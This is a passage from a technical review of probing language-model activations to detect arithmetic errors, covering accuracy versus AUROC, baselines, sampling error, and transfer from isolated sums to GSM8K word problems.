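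The 50.5% accuracy is still far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten equally common digits, so the model may have made some progress on B before the chain begins. But that accuracy is too low for a detector that has to determine whether a particular result will be wrong.

Interventions also suggest that the model takes its final answer from the written chain. In the earlier version, Kudo and colleagues replaced activations in the problem statement with activations from a different problem. The model's answer always changed to that of the other problem when it wrote its own chain, but never changed when the researchers forced it to follow the original chain. In the 2026 version, once the chain was complete, changing activations in the chain could alter the final answer, but changing those in the problem statement could not.

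This fits how information moves between layers. The early layers at one token cannot use a result that the late layers computed at the previous token. Once the model outputs that result as text, it becomes part of the input, and every layer can use it in the next step.

However, some information about a coming error may be present before the equals sign. Kudo and colleagues found that when Llama-3.2-3B wrote a wrong value for B, the probes had often predicted the correct value at an earlier token. They describe individual cases and give no error rate. Comparing probe readings from several tokens could show whether such a change in value is a useful warning of an error.

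Errors in the final answer can be partly predicted early in a solution. Yuan and colleagues probed Qwen2.5-3B at the end of the first step of its solutions and obtained an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.800 for the full solution on the same 89 cases. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the first step is wide, from 0.634 to 0.840. The timing varied between models. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap between the scores of wrong and correct solutions was widest (0.41) at the first step, while in Qwen2.5-7B it grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the course of the solution.

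Kudo and colleagues' results suggest that, at the first step, the model has not yet computed sums that come several steps later, so the first-step probe is unlikely to detect that a particular one will go wrong. It could instead detect a poor choice of method or an unusually hard problem.

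## Testing a detector against chance and stronger baselines

A probe can predict errors better than chance by recognising unusually hard problems, without detecting any particular mistake. The best Gemma detectors reach about 95% accuracy. Comparing that accuracy with guessing shows whether the detectors have learned anything, but showing whether they needed the activations requires a comparison with simpler predictors, such as those based on the operands or the model's output probabilities.

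### Accuracy, chance and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of cases that a detector classifies correctly. The usual reference point is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the more common label. If a share $\pi$ of the cases are errors, it is

$$\text{majority baseline} = \max(\pi,\ 1-\pi).$$

A baseline that labels every answer as correct is 50% accurate on the balanced set that Sun and colleagues used and 98.96% accurate on the full run of three-digit additions, where 1.04% of answers are wrong. A detector with 95% accuracy is far above this baseline on the balanced set but below it on the full run.

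Digit probes have a different chance level. With eight equally common digits, a guess is right 12.5% of the time. The first digits of ordinary sums are less evenly distributed, because many more pairs of three-digit numbers have sums in the 900s than in the 200s. Of all such sums below 1,000, fewer than 2% begin with 2, while a probe that always predicted 9 would be right about 23% of the time.

AUROC, the probability that a random wrong case scores higher than a random correct one, does not depend on how common errors are. It also needs no threshold, which makes it hard to compare with accuracy. A pair of digit probes gives only a yes or a no. If it flags a share $s$ of the errors and passes a share $q$ of the correct cases, and ties count as half, then

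$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{s+q}{2},$$

which equals its accuracy on a balanced set. For a detector with graded scores, AUROC is usually the higher of the two. If the scores of wrong and correct cases follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 88%, and a balanced accuracy of 95% to an AUROC of about 0.99. The AUROC of 0.956 that Yuan and colleagues report for final-answer errors is therefore a weaker result than 95% accuracy would be.

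### Sampling error and picking the best score

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. For an accuracy $a$ on $n$ independent cases, the 95% margin is $\pm 1.96\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, the same formula used to define the reliable layer. The margin is about 3 percentage points for 95% accuracy on 240 sums. For 85% accuracy on the 137 test steps from written solutions, it is about 6 points, a range from 79% to 91%.

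Many of the differences one might want to interpret fall within these margins. With zero, one and two solved examples in the prompt, the best detectors' scores correspond to 227, 230 and 229 correct classifications out of 240, so there is no reason to think one example works better than none.

When two detectors classify the same sums, only the sums on which they disagree help rank them. Suppose one detector gets 229 right and the other gets 223. They disagree on ten sums, and the first is right on eight of those. Ten tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so the first detector's lead of six sums, or 2.5 percentage points, would be weak evidence that it is better.

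Reporting the best of many scores adds a bias that the margin does not include. Five detectors at each of 26 layers give 130 scores to choose from. If all 130 detectors were guessing independently, the best would be expected to reach about 58% on 240 sums. If 20 of the late-layer detectors each had a true accuracy of 93%, the best of them would be expected to score about 96%.

Real detectors are tested on the same sums, and neighbouring layers hold similar activations, so the actual inflation is smaller. Picking the best result could easily explain a rise from 93% to 95%, but not one from 50% to 95%.

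The standard remedy is to add a third set of examples, the validation set. Researchers use it to choose the layer and the type of detector, and use the test set only once, for the final score. Sun and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, fixed the layer in advance at 70% of the model's depth. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, shortlisted layers with one randomly initialised probe, then picked the final layer by averaging the results of seven others. He also checked the results on a separate test split, where they differed by 4.3% on average.

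Accuracy on the training examples is as uninformative here as it was for Yuan and colleagues' probes, because the weights again outnumber the examples. To fit 560 training examples perfectly, a linear probe on Gemma has to satisfy

$$w\cdot h_i + b = y_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,560,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a wrong sum and −1 for a correct one. That is 560 equations with over 2,000 unknown weights, so unless some activations are exact combinations of others, a solution exists for every possible labelling, including one chosen by coin tosses. The MLP detector has over a million weights and even more freedom.

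### How many flags are real errors

A balanced test set also hides how often a flag would be right in ordinary use. Let $s$ again be the share of errors that the detector flags and $q$ the share of correct cases that it passes. The share of flags that are real errors, called precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-q)(1-\pi)}.$$

The table applies this to 10,000 isolated sums and to 10,000 correctly formatted steps in written solutions. Its figures are based on Gemma's error rates and on the assumption that each detector is equally accurate on right and wrong cases.

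| Per 10,000 cases | Isolated sums | Steps in written solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Detector accuracy | 95% | 85% |
| Wrong results | 104 | 590 |
| Wrong results flagged | 99 | 502 |
| Correct results flagged | 495 | 1,412 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 17% | 26% |

The less accurate detector has the higher precision because errors are almost six times as common in its data. In both cases, most flags are false alarms. Small changes in the error rate also affect precision. Sun and colleagues also report an accuracy of 98.6% for Gemma with two solved examples, which would mean an error rate of 1.4% and a precision of 21%.

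A detector that catches 95% of the errors on isolated sums can wrongly flag at most about 1% of the correct sums if half of its flags are to be real errors. With a graded score, raising the threshold brings the detector closer to this target. Under the two-bell-curve assumption, a detector with 95% balanced accuracy could catch half of the errors while flagging only 0.05% of the correct sums, so about nine in ten flags would be real errors.

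The balanced test set has only about 120 correct sums, too few to confirm such a low false-alarm rate. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.5%. Sums in the 200s are also far more common in the set than in ordinary use, so an average over its digits may not apply to ordinary use.

Gemma answered more than 316,000 sums correctly in the full run, and the balanced set used about 400 of them. Running a finished detector on a few thousand of the remaining correct answers would measure the false-alarm rate directly.

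### What beating chance leaves open

A detector can beat 50% by using anything that differs between the right and wrong sums in its data, possibly including the carry. As an earlier section showed, flagging every sum whose tens digits add to 9 could reach about 95% if Gemma's errors occurred only in those sums. Operand size could also help if the model fails more often on some ranges of numbers than on others.

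An operand-only baseline would measure how accurately such shortcuts alone can predict errors. It learns the same correct/wrong labels as the probe, but its only input is the six operand digits. If it matched the probe, the probe's accuracy would not be evidence that activations reveal more than how hard the sum is. Sun and colleagues do not report such a baseline.

The way equations were chosen from the written solutions gives a detector another possible shortcut. Each solution supplied one equation, either the first wrong one or, if all were right, the first in the solution. Every correct example is therefore the first equation in its solution, while a wrong example may come later. Later equations may also have larger operands, because they can include a running total, as in 771+611=1382.

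Suppose a share $f$ of the wrong examples come after the first equation. A detector that flagged everything except first equations would make no false alarms and catch those errors. On a balanced set its accuracy would be

$$\frac{1+f}{2},$$

or 85% if $f$ were 0.7. The detectors that Sun and colleagues trained on written solutions reached 80% to 90%, and the positions of the errors are not reported.

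Some evidence suggests that the detectors did not use this shortcut. They were at or near chance until about layer 15, whereas a probe could read the operands of isolated sums at layer 5. A difference in operand length should be readable just as early, so a detector using it should have beaten chance sooner. A better check is to train a detector only on isolated sums, where it could not learn the shortcut, and test it on written solutions.

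Output confidence is probably the most important rival explanation. At the equals sign, Gemma assigns a probability $P(d)$ to each digit $d$ that could come next. A simple detector computes

$$c = \max_d P(d)$$

and flags the sum when $c$ is low. It needs only a threshold. It is also available at almost the same moment as a probe at layer 25. Sun and colleagues do not report this comparison either.

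Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, made it for trivia questions. They tested seven models on 500 questions from the TriviaQA dataset, using logistic probes on the activations and, as a baseline, the probability of the generated answer adjusted for its length. The baseline had the higher AUROC in five of the seven models:

| Model | Probe | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|
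| GPT-2 Small | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 |

With 500 questions, the standard error of one AUROC is about 0.025, so only the gaps in the last two rows are clearly larger than chance variation. The comparison favoured the probes, because each probe score is the best of five token positions at the best layer.

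Roy and colleagues argue that probes still have one advantage over output confidence, because they can flag an answer before the model writes any of it. Their confidence baseline can't do this because it covers the whole answer, but the probability of a sum's first digit is available before the model writes that digit.

For arithmetic in a fixed format, an even stronger baseline is a program that reads an equation such as 327+471=898 from the text, adds the operands and finds the error every time. A probe can't beat this on accuracy. It is useful only if it flags the error before the result appears, reveals something about the model, or uses methods that carry over to mistakes no program can check.

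### Control tasks, grouped splits and same-problem comparisons

Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* offers a way to test how much a probe can memorise. In a control task, the researchers replace the real labels with random ones that stay fixed for each type of input. In their language experiments, every word type received a random label that it kept wherever it occurred. The activations cannot contain a pattern for such labels, so a probe can only do well by learning which input has which label. The difference between the two accuracies is called selectivity:

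$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A control for error detection could assign a random label, "correct" or "wrong", to each of the 100 pairs of tens digits. With 560 training sums, each pair would occur five or six times on average. If the MLP detector did well on this control, it would have enough capacity to learn from the operands which kinds of sum Gemma gets wrong. Giving every sum its own random label would not work, because the training labels would be unrelated to the test labels, and even a probe that memorized them would score at chance on the test sums.

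A simpler test is to train probes on shuffled labels. When Carmichael did this with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the probes averaged 0.014 on his correlation measure, compared with 0.292 for the probe trained on the real labels. A result like this rules out mistakes in the evaluation that would let any probe succeed. It doesn't rule out the carry shortcut, because shuffling also breaks the link between carries and errors.

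Random splits can leak information when the data contain closely related examples. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, describes this mistake and another in his own earlier work. He had built several rows from each source item and split the rows at random, so some test rows came from the same items as training rows. He had also trained a probe to compare two answers in random order but tested it with the better answer always first, and the probe learned to favor the first position. Splitting by question and scoring both orders removed these problems.

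Three-digit sums also come in reversed pairs, such as 327+471 and 471+327, which count as separate examples. Sun and colleagues used about 400 of Gemma's 3,329 errors. If Gemma made every mistake in both orders, about one in eight of the errors used would have its reversed version in the set. After a 70/30 split, about ten of the 120 wrong test sums would have their reversed version in the training set, too few to explain much of the 95%.

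Templates are a greater concern in the written solutions. Sun and colleagues turned each word problem into a template and filled it with new numbers. They describe an 80/20 split but do not say whether they kept problems from the same template together. If Gemma fails more often on some templates, a detector could learn to recognise those templates. A grouped split would prevent this by placing all problems from a template in either the training set or the test set.

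Even with a grouped split, a detector can succeed by recognising hard problems. Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same problem tests for this. Kirin studied answers to synthetic logic puzzles from Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times per token. He used only the first 48 tokens of each answer and excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion by then. Across questions, a linear probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probability of the generated tokens.

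On 1,164 further questions, however, token probability combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the probe. Adding the activations to that baseline raised AUROC by about 0.05, but this gain is too uncertain to count as established. Kirin then compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. This is better than chance, but the exact size of the effect is unclear because the sampling margin is about 10 points even if the pairs are independent. A language model fine-tuned to read the same tokens did about as well, which suggests that much of the signal was in the visible text.

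This method does not directly apply to a probe at the equals sign. If Gemma answers the same prompt several times, the activation at that token is identical each time because the sampled digits come later, so the probe gives every answer the same score, whether right or wrong.

A close substitute would use sums that Gemma gets right in one order and wrong in the other, since reversing a sum such as 327+471 changes neither the result nor the carries. If a detector gave the order Gemma gets wrong the higher score well over half the time, it would have to be using more than the sum's difficulty. Gemma's answers to almost every ordered pair already exist, so finding these cases would take no further runs.

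### What activations add to other signals

A baseline can score nearly as well as a probe and still miss different errors. Measuring how much activations add to the baseline is therefore more informative than comparing the two scores. No study of single arithmetic steps has measured this for the detectors described so far, but researchers have measured it on other tasks.

Carmichael studied ordinary text from Wikipedia. For each token, he measured the loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. He then trained linear probes on middle-layer activations to predict whether the loss would be higher or lower than output confidence suggested. To evaluate the probes, he ranked the tokens by probe score, by loss and by two control variables, the model's highest output probability and the length of the activation vector. He removed whatever the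 controls could predict from the other two rankings and correlated the remainders:

$$\rho_{\text{partial}} = \operatorname{corr}\big(r_{\text{probe}\mid\text{controls}},\ r_{\text{loss}\mid\text{controls}}\big).$$

In the small GPT-2 model, the ordinary correlation was 0.514 and the controlled one was 0.289. Across 14 models, the controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average (range 43.8% to 75.8%). Adding the entropy of the output distribution as a third control reduced the GPT-2 correlation further, to 0.211.

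Some of this overlap is built into the task. Loss depends directly on the output probabilities, so confidence should predict much of it. Whether the first digit is correct also depends directly on those probabilities, because Gemma is wrong exactly when its most probable digit is not the true one. A large overlap would therefore be unsurprising in arithmetic.

The controlled correlation varied greatly by model. It was 0.300 in Phi-3 Mini and 0.313 in Mistral 7B, but only 0.091 in Llama 3.2 3B and 0.093 in Llama 3.1 8B, below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the limit of detection. Yet Goel and colleagues detected planted arithmetic errors almost perfectly with both Llama models. A model with little extra signal about its next-token loss can evidently still have a clear signal about a wrong number in the text, so Carmichael's figures are a poor guide to how well any particular arithmetic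 detector will work.

Li and colleagues measured the added value of activations more directly. They first combined everything they could obtain without activations: the answer itself, its length and format, its full text, the output probabilities and agreement between repeated answers, and the text of the prompt. A separate logistic regression scored each type of information, and another learned to combine the scores into a baseline $S^*$. They then added the score of an activation probe $H$ and calculated

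$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S^*+H) - \text{AUROC}(S^*).$$

Both tasks came from cybersecurity. In the first, the models had to recall the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and an invented identifier counted as an error. The second consisted of multiple-choice questions.

| Task and model | Baseline | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
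| Identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

The probes scored highest on identifiers but improved least on the baseline there, because a baseline of 0.9889 leaves little room for improvement. The absolute gains therefore overstate the difference between the tasks. As a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, the gains are much closer, at about 14% for both models on identifiers and 16% and 24% on multiple choice. All four confidence intervals were above zero.

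The gain also depended on how thorough the baseline was, since a weak baseline makes activations look more useful. When Li and colleagues added Llama's full response to the multiple-choice baseline, which had contained only the text of the chosen option, the gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. For long written solutions, even surface features of the text can form a strong baseline. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the strongest baseline without activations used just eleven features of the text.

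For Gemma's sums, the equivalent baseline would combine the six operand digits with the probability of each possible next digit. Adding the layer 25 detector to this baseline would show how much of the 95% depends on information already available from the model's input and output.

### Errors that a model repeats

Low confidence is useful as a warning only if the model is unsure when it is wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats. For each wrong answer, they had the model answer the question 15 more times with some randomness. If all 15 answers had the same meaning as the original, they called the error self-consistent. They then tested detectors on two sets with equal numbers of errors, one containing only self-consistent errors and the other only inconsistent ones.

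For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the AUROC of every method fell:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Variation in meaning between answers | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Probe on activations | 0.925 | 0.792 |

The third method must fail here because it treats agreement between answers as a sign of correctness. The probe's score fell the least, but it still dropped by 0.13. Across four models and two sets of questions, the loss for probes trained and tested on the same dataset ranged from 0.06 to 0.14. As models got larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so the remaining errors are harder to detect on average.

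These were science and trivia questions, where a model may have learned a false fact. A repeated arithmetic error may have a different cause, but its effect on confidence would be similar. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the output probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If Gemma gave a probability of 0.9 to 8, the wrong first digit in 898, and 0.1 to the correct digit, 7, it would choose the 8 about 99% of the time, and all 15 samples would begin with 8 in about 83% of cases.

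If most of Gemma's errors come from carries that it nearly gets right, its probabilities should often be more evenly split between digits on those sums, and a confidence threshold would already catch many of the errors. A probe would be most useful for the errors in which Gemma gives the wrong digit a high probability. Sorting the 120 or so wrong test sums by the probability of the written digit would show how many of these the probe detects, which the overall accuracy of 95% does not.

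## Transfer from isolated sums to steps in written solutions

In practice, a sum such as 327+471= usually appears within a larger problem, after a question and perhaps several earlier results. A detector trained on isolated sums may not work there, because the preceding text can affect the activation at the equals sign. Sun and colleagues tested this on steps that Gemma wrote while solving word problems.

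### A test set made from GSM8K

The problems come from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school-level word problems. Sun and colleagues kept the problems that need only addition. They used another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to replace the numbers in each problem with variables, then checked 20 of the resulting templates by hand. Filling a template with random whole numbers from 100 to 999 produces a new problem with the same wording.

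The prompt told Gemma to write every step in the form a+b=c. In the flour problem, the expected solution has three steps:

$$771+611=1382, \qquad 1382+505=1887, \qquad 1887+758=2645.$$

Gemma merged the first two steps into 771+611+505=1987, which is 100 too high, and then wrote 1987+758=2745. The second equation is correct, even though 2745 is the wrong answer to the problem. A detector of arithmetic errors should therefore flag only the first equation.

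The merged equation breaks the required format because it has three operands. Of Gemma's steps, 17% also broke the format. If the program that collected the equations accepted only those with two operands, it would have missed the mistake and counted this solution among the correct examples.

Taking one equation from each solution gave 685 steps, roughly half of them wrong. Only 5.9% of the correctly formatted steps were wrong, so if half of the 685 are wrong, Gemma must have written at least 5,800 steps to produce that many errors. Generating the solutions took 90 hours on a graphics card.

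### Detectors trained on steps and on sums

Sun and colleagues first trained new detectors on 548 of the steps and tested them on the other 137. The new detectors were 80% to 90% accurate in the late layers. They then applied the detectors trained on isolated sums to the written steps without further training, and these reached about 85% accuracy.

The detectors trained on sums and those trained on steps had almost the same number of training examples (560 and 548), so the comparison is fair. The detectors trained on sums did not do clearly worse, as they should have if Gemma encoded digits differently inside a word problem. This suggests that unfamiliar activations explain little of the fall from 95% to about 85%.

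Sun and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the surrounding text, which may add noise to the activation. Longer results are another possible cause. Two random numbers between 100 and 999 add up to 1,000 or more about 60% of the time, and the first digit after the equals sign is then always 1. In the incorrect result 1987, the mistake is in the second digit. On isolated sums, by contrast, the results had three digits, so the detector only had to judge the next digit. Sun and colleagues do not say whether they left out steps with four-digit results. Separate accuracies for three-digit and four-digit results would show how much the length matters.

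One transferred detector also comes with counts. When Sun and colleagues ran the single MLP at layer 25 over all 685 steps to choose which ones Gemma should redo, it flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. If $W$ of the steps are wrong, its accuracy was

$$\frac{178 + (685 - W - 22)}{685}.$$

The detector's accuracy is 85% if $W$, the number of wrong steps, is 259 (38% of the steps), but only 73% if half the steps are wrong. It would have caught 69% of the errors in the first case and 52% in the second. These counts treat a step as wrong if any digit was wrong, but the detector had learned only about the hundreds digit, so errors in other digits may explain some of the misses. In both cases there were far more missed errors than false alarms, which the accuracy alone doesn't show.

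The transfer from sums to word problems is also narrower than it might seem, because Gemma wrote its answers to the isolated sums in the same bracketed a+b=c format as in the word problems. The tokens just before the equals sign are therefore similar in both settings, which differ mainly in the earlier text.

### Subtraction, longer numbers and a second model

Sun and colleagues also tested error detectors in the experiments with subtraction, longer numbers and Phi-3 that confirmed the results for digit probes. For subtraction, they trained new probes on a mix of 800 additions and 800 subtractions, and detection remained about as accurate as before. For longer numbers, they used 900 additions with operands between 100 and 99,999, balanced by first digit, and detection remained strong.

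On Phi-3, the detectors exceeded 90% on isolated sums in the deeper layers, and they worked well on the structured word problems too.

These results make it less likely that the method depends on a peculiarity of Gemma or of three-digit addition. But in each experiment the probes' training data included examples of the kind they were tested on, so the results are not evidence of transfer. Sun and colleagues do not report whether a detector trained only on additions can find errors in subtractions, or whether one trained on written steps works on isolated sums.

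### Free-form solutions

In the hardest test, Sun and colleagues dropped the equation format and asked Gemma to think step by step and write a numbered list whose steps could mix words and calculations. GPT-4.1-mini extracted the operands and the result from each step. The probes, trained on isolated additions with three to five digits, then read the activation at the token before the result.

Half of the test steps were wrong. The table gives each detector's accuracy and, for the pairs, the accuracy of their two digit probes:

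| Detector | Written digit | True digit | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single MLP | – | – | 72.1% |
| MLP pair | 85.5% | 69.0% | 70.3% |
| Joint circular | – | – | 69.0% |
| Logistic pair | 87.0% | 64.1% | 67.5% |
| Circular pair | 66.3% | 49.3% | 61.3% |

Each figure is the best across all layers, which makes it slightly too high.

Most of the drop in accuracy is on the true digit. The MLP probe still reads the written digit correctly 85.5% of the time, but the true digit only 69.0% of the time. If it also reads the true digit correctly 85.5% of the time when Gemma is right, it must do so only about 53% of the time when Gemma is wrong. The circular probe reads the true digit correctly 49.3% of the time, which is no better than always giving the digit that Gemma writes.

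The pairs also do worse than their digit probes would suggest. If the two probes in a pair made independent mistakes, spread evenly over nine possible first digits, the MLP pair would be 77% accurate, the logistic pair 75% and the circular pair 63%. A likely reason is that the true-digit probe often predicts the written digit when Gemma is wrong, so the two probes agree and the pair misses the error.

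The score may have fallen to 72% because the information is weaker in free-form text, or because it takes a form there that a probe trained on bare equations cannot read. Training detectors directly on free-form steps would help distinguish between these explanations, as training on structured steps did for those steps, but Sun and colleagues report no such detectors. Labelling mistakes by GPT-4.1-mini could also lower the score. The researchers checked 20 extractions by hand and found them reliable, but even if all 20 were correct, that would be compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

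### Position and size as a shortcut

In the structured steps, correct examples are always first equations and wrong ones may come later, so a detector could gain accuracy by recognising later steps. If each step has a 5.9% chance of being wrong, which is Gemma's error rate, the first error in a three-step solution comes after the first equation about 65% of the time. Flagging every equation except the first would give a balanced accuracy of 82%, which is within the range of the detectors trained on steps.

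A detector could apply this rule using the size of the numbers instead of counting steps, because the running totals in later equations average about 1,100 after one addition and often have four digits. It could also use the length of the problem. At the same error rate per step, a two-step solution contains a mistake 11% of the time and a five-step solution 26% of the time, so the wrong examples come disproportionately from longer problems. The question comes before every equation, so a detector could use problem length even at the first one.

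The detectors trained on isolated sums cannot have learned any of this, so their 85% score is the best evidence that position is not the main explanation.

Even so, the sampling could inflate these detectors' accuracy. A pair of probes trained on three-digit operands may misread digits once the running total reaches four digits. If both readings are random, they differ about seven times in eight, and the pair flags the step. Every later step in this test set is wrong, so each of those flags counts as a success. If half the wrong examples were later steps and a detector flagged all of those steps, it could score 85% overall with only 80% accuracy on first equations.

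The simplest control is to test only on first equations, both right and wrong, which requires no new solutions. To include later steps, researchers could match each wrong step with a correct one from the same template and position, with the same number of digits in the operands and results and no earlier mistake in the solution. Using the same template also removes problem length as a clue. If the matching works, a classifier that sees only the position and the number of digits should perform at chance.

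### Number probes that transfer in only one direction

Štefánik and colleagues found a limit on transfer that seems at odds with the 85%. They trained sine-wave probes to read numbers already present in the input of Llama 3.2 1B, some on ordinary text and others on synthetic arithmetic prompts. Both kinds worked well on the type of text they were trained on. The probes trained on ordinary text also worked on synthetic prompts, but those trained on synthetic prompts did not work on ordinary text. Štefánik and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions about models from synthetic data alone.

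Sun and colleagues relied on transfer from synthetic sums to word problems, the direction that failed for Llama. The shared equation format probably explains much of their success. When they removed it, accuracy fell to 72%, which is consistent with the results for Llama. The tasks also differ, since the probes for Llama had to pick out one number from a thousand, while an error detector only has to choose between "correct" and "wrong".

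Ordinary language may not be what made the better probes transfer. About 84% of the roughly 676,000 texts that Štefánik and colleagues list come from three collections of mathematical and numerical reasoning problems. If they sampled from each collection in proportion to its size, the "ordinary" training data contained a lot of arithmetic. The variety of the training data may have mattered more, and a detector trained on sums in many formats might work better on free-form solutions.

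### Predicting success from the question alone

A different kind of probe does much worse on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly from the activation at the end of the question, before it had written anything. They averaged the activations for questions the model got right, $\mu_{\text{right}}$, and for those it got wrong, $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$, and scored a new activation $h$ by its position along the line between the two averages:

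$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint. They trained this probe on trivia questions in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then tested it on other subjects, including isolated operations such as "What is 5 plus 2?" and the original GSM8K problems. The table gives the AUROC for each model:

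| Model | Trivia | Isolated operations | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

A direction learned from trivia predicts success on isolated arithmetic operations at least as well as on trivia in five of the six models, and it fails only on the word problems. This is evidence against Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' suggestion that models may represent factual and arithmetic correctness along different directions.

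Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained the probe on GSM8K itself, and it was still only 65% to 67% accurate, so poor transfer doesn't fully explain its weak results there. Chance is probably 50% here, because the trivia-trained probes scored almost exactly that on GSM8K in every model, although the models' success rates ranged from 11% to 44%. The activations at the end of a word problem evidently contain little information that a linear probe of this kind can use.

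That is understandable, because the prompts asked for the answer at once, without working, so one prediction had to cover the interpretation of the problem and every calculation in it. The model may have done few of those calculations by the time the probe reads the activation. Kudo and colleagues found that when models write out their steps, most intermediate values become readable only after the writing begins. At an equals sign, by contrast, the operands and the operation are already in the text, and by a late layer the model has done most of the one calculation the detector has to check.

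The good results on isolated operations need a different explanation, because the model hasn't written anything there either. These questions range from 5 plus 2 to products such as 531 times 955, and a probe can do well by recognising which are hard.

The low scores on GSM8K are compatible with the 85% on written steps, since the two studies used different models and prompts and predicted different things. For a closer comparison, researchers could have one model write out its solutions and probe it at the end of the question and at each equals sign. If the probe's accuracy rose sharply at the equals signs, that would confirm that the signal comes from the individual calculation.

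### Multiplication, division and larger models

No experiment has tested these detectors on multiplication or division, either in isolation or within a solution. Results from Štefánik and colleagues suggest that multiplication would be harder. Their probes could not read the result from any layer for 26.1% of the multiplications that Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly, compared with 1.4% of the additions. A detector that compared the written result with the probe's reading would therefore raise a false alarm on at least a quarter of the correct products. Reading only the first digit would be easier, but it would help only if most wrong products had a wrong first digit, as Gemma's wrong sums do.

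The word problems are also restricted to a single operation. Problems that mix operations would include steps where the model uses the wrong one, and the detectors described here were not trained on examples of that mistake.

Both models that Sun and colleagues tested have fewer than four billion parameters. Errors are even harder to collect from larger models, which get very few simple sums wrong. At the 0.05% error rate that Kadlčík and colleagues measured for OLMo 2 32B, running all 320,400 three-digit additions would yield about 160 errors, far fewer than the 400 or so in Gemma's balanced set. Researchers would need longer numbers or harder operations to train a detector for such a model, and the model's remaining mistakes may not be concentrated in a single digit.

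## Wrong values already in the text and solutions that end wrong

Natural errors in simple sums become scarce as models improve, but planted errors and wrong final answers to harder problems are easy to collect in large numbers.

### Planted errors in multi-step solutions

Goel and colleagues generated their 500 problems from twelve templates, on topics such as percentages, rates and compound interest. Each problem takes two to four steps. Of the 1,400 solutions, 500 are clean and 900 contain a planted error. The error is in the first step in 500 of those 900. A program recalculated all later steps from the wrong value, so they are consistent with the mistake.

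At the best layer, their logistic probes separated clean texts from corrupted ones with an AUROC between 0.985 and 0.997 in all five model variants. Keeping all versions of a problem on the same side of the train-test split changed the AUROC by at most 0.003.

The scores on errors of a kind missing from the training data varied with the type:

| Planted error | Example | AUROC when unseen in training |
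|---|---|---|
| Off by one | 16 instead of 15 | 0.916–0.992 |
| Wrong operation | 3+3 instead of 3×3 | 0.930–1.00 |
| Wrong percentage | 70% instead of 30% | 0.987–1.00 |
| Wrong unit | Hours instead of minutes | 1.00 |
| Wrong magnitude | 150 instead of 15 | 1.00 |

The probes therefore learned something that the five types have in common. They did worst on off-by-one errors, which change the value least.

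### Wrong or merely unexpected

A planted value is usually both wrong and unexpected. When a model reads a solution, it assigns a probability to each token before it gets there, and a standard measure of surprise is

$$s = -\ln P(\text{token}\mid\text{earlier text}).$$

Suppose a model gives the correct first digit of 327+471, which is 7, a probability of 0.98 and the digit 8 a probability of 0.01. The surprise at the first digit (the negative natural log of its probability) is 4.6 if a researcher plants the wrong answer 898, and 0.02 if the text has the correct answer 798. A probe that detected only surprise would tell these two texts apart.

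The same probe would fail on the model's own mistakes. If a model writes 898 because it gave the 8 a probability of 0.9, the surprise (one minus that probability) is only 0.1.

Goel and colleagues compared their probes with six measures of uncertainty, the best of which reached only 0.57 to 0.69. However, they computed these measures from what the model wrote after reading the corrupted text. The relevant comparison would use the probability the model assigned to the planted value.

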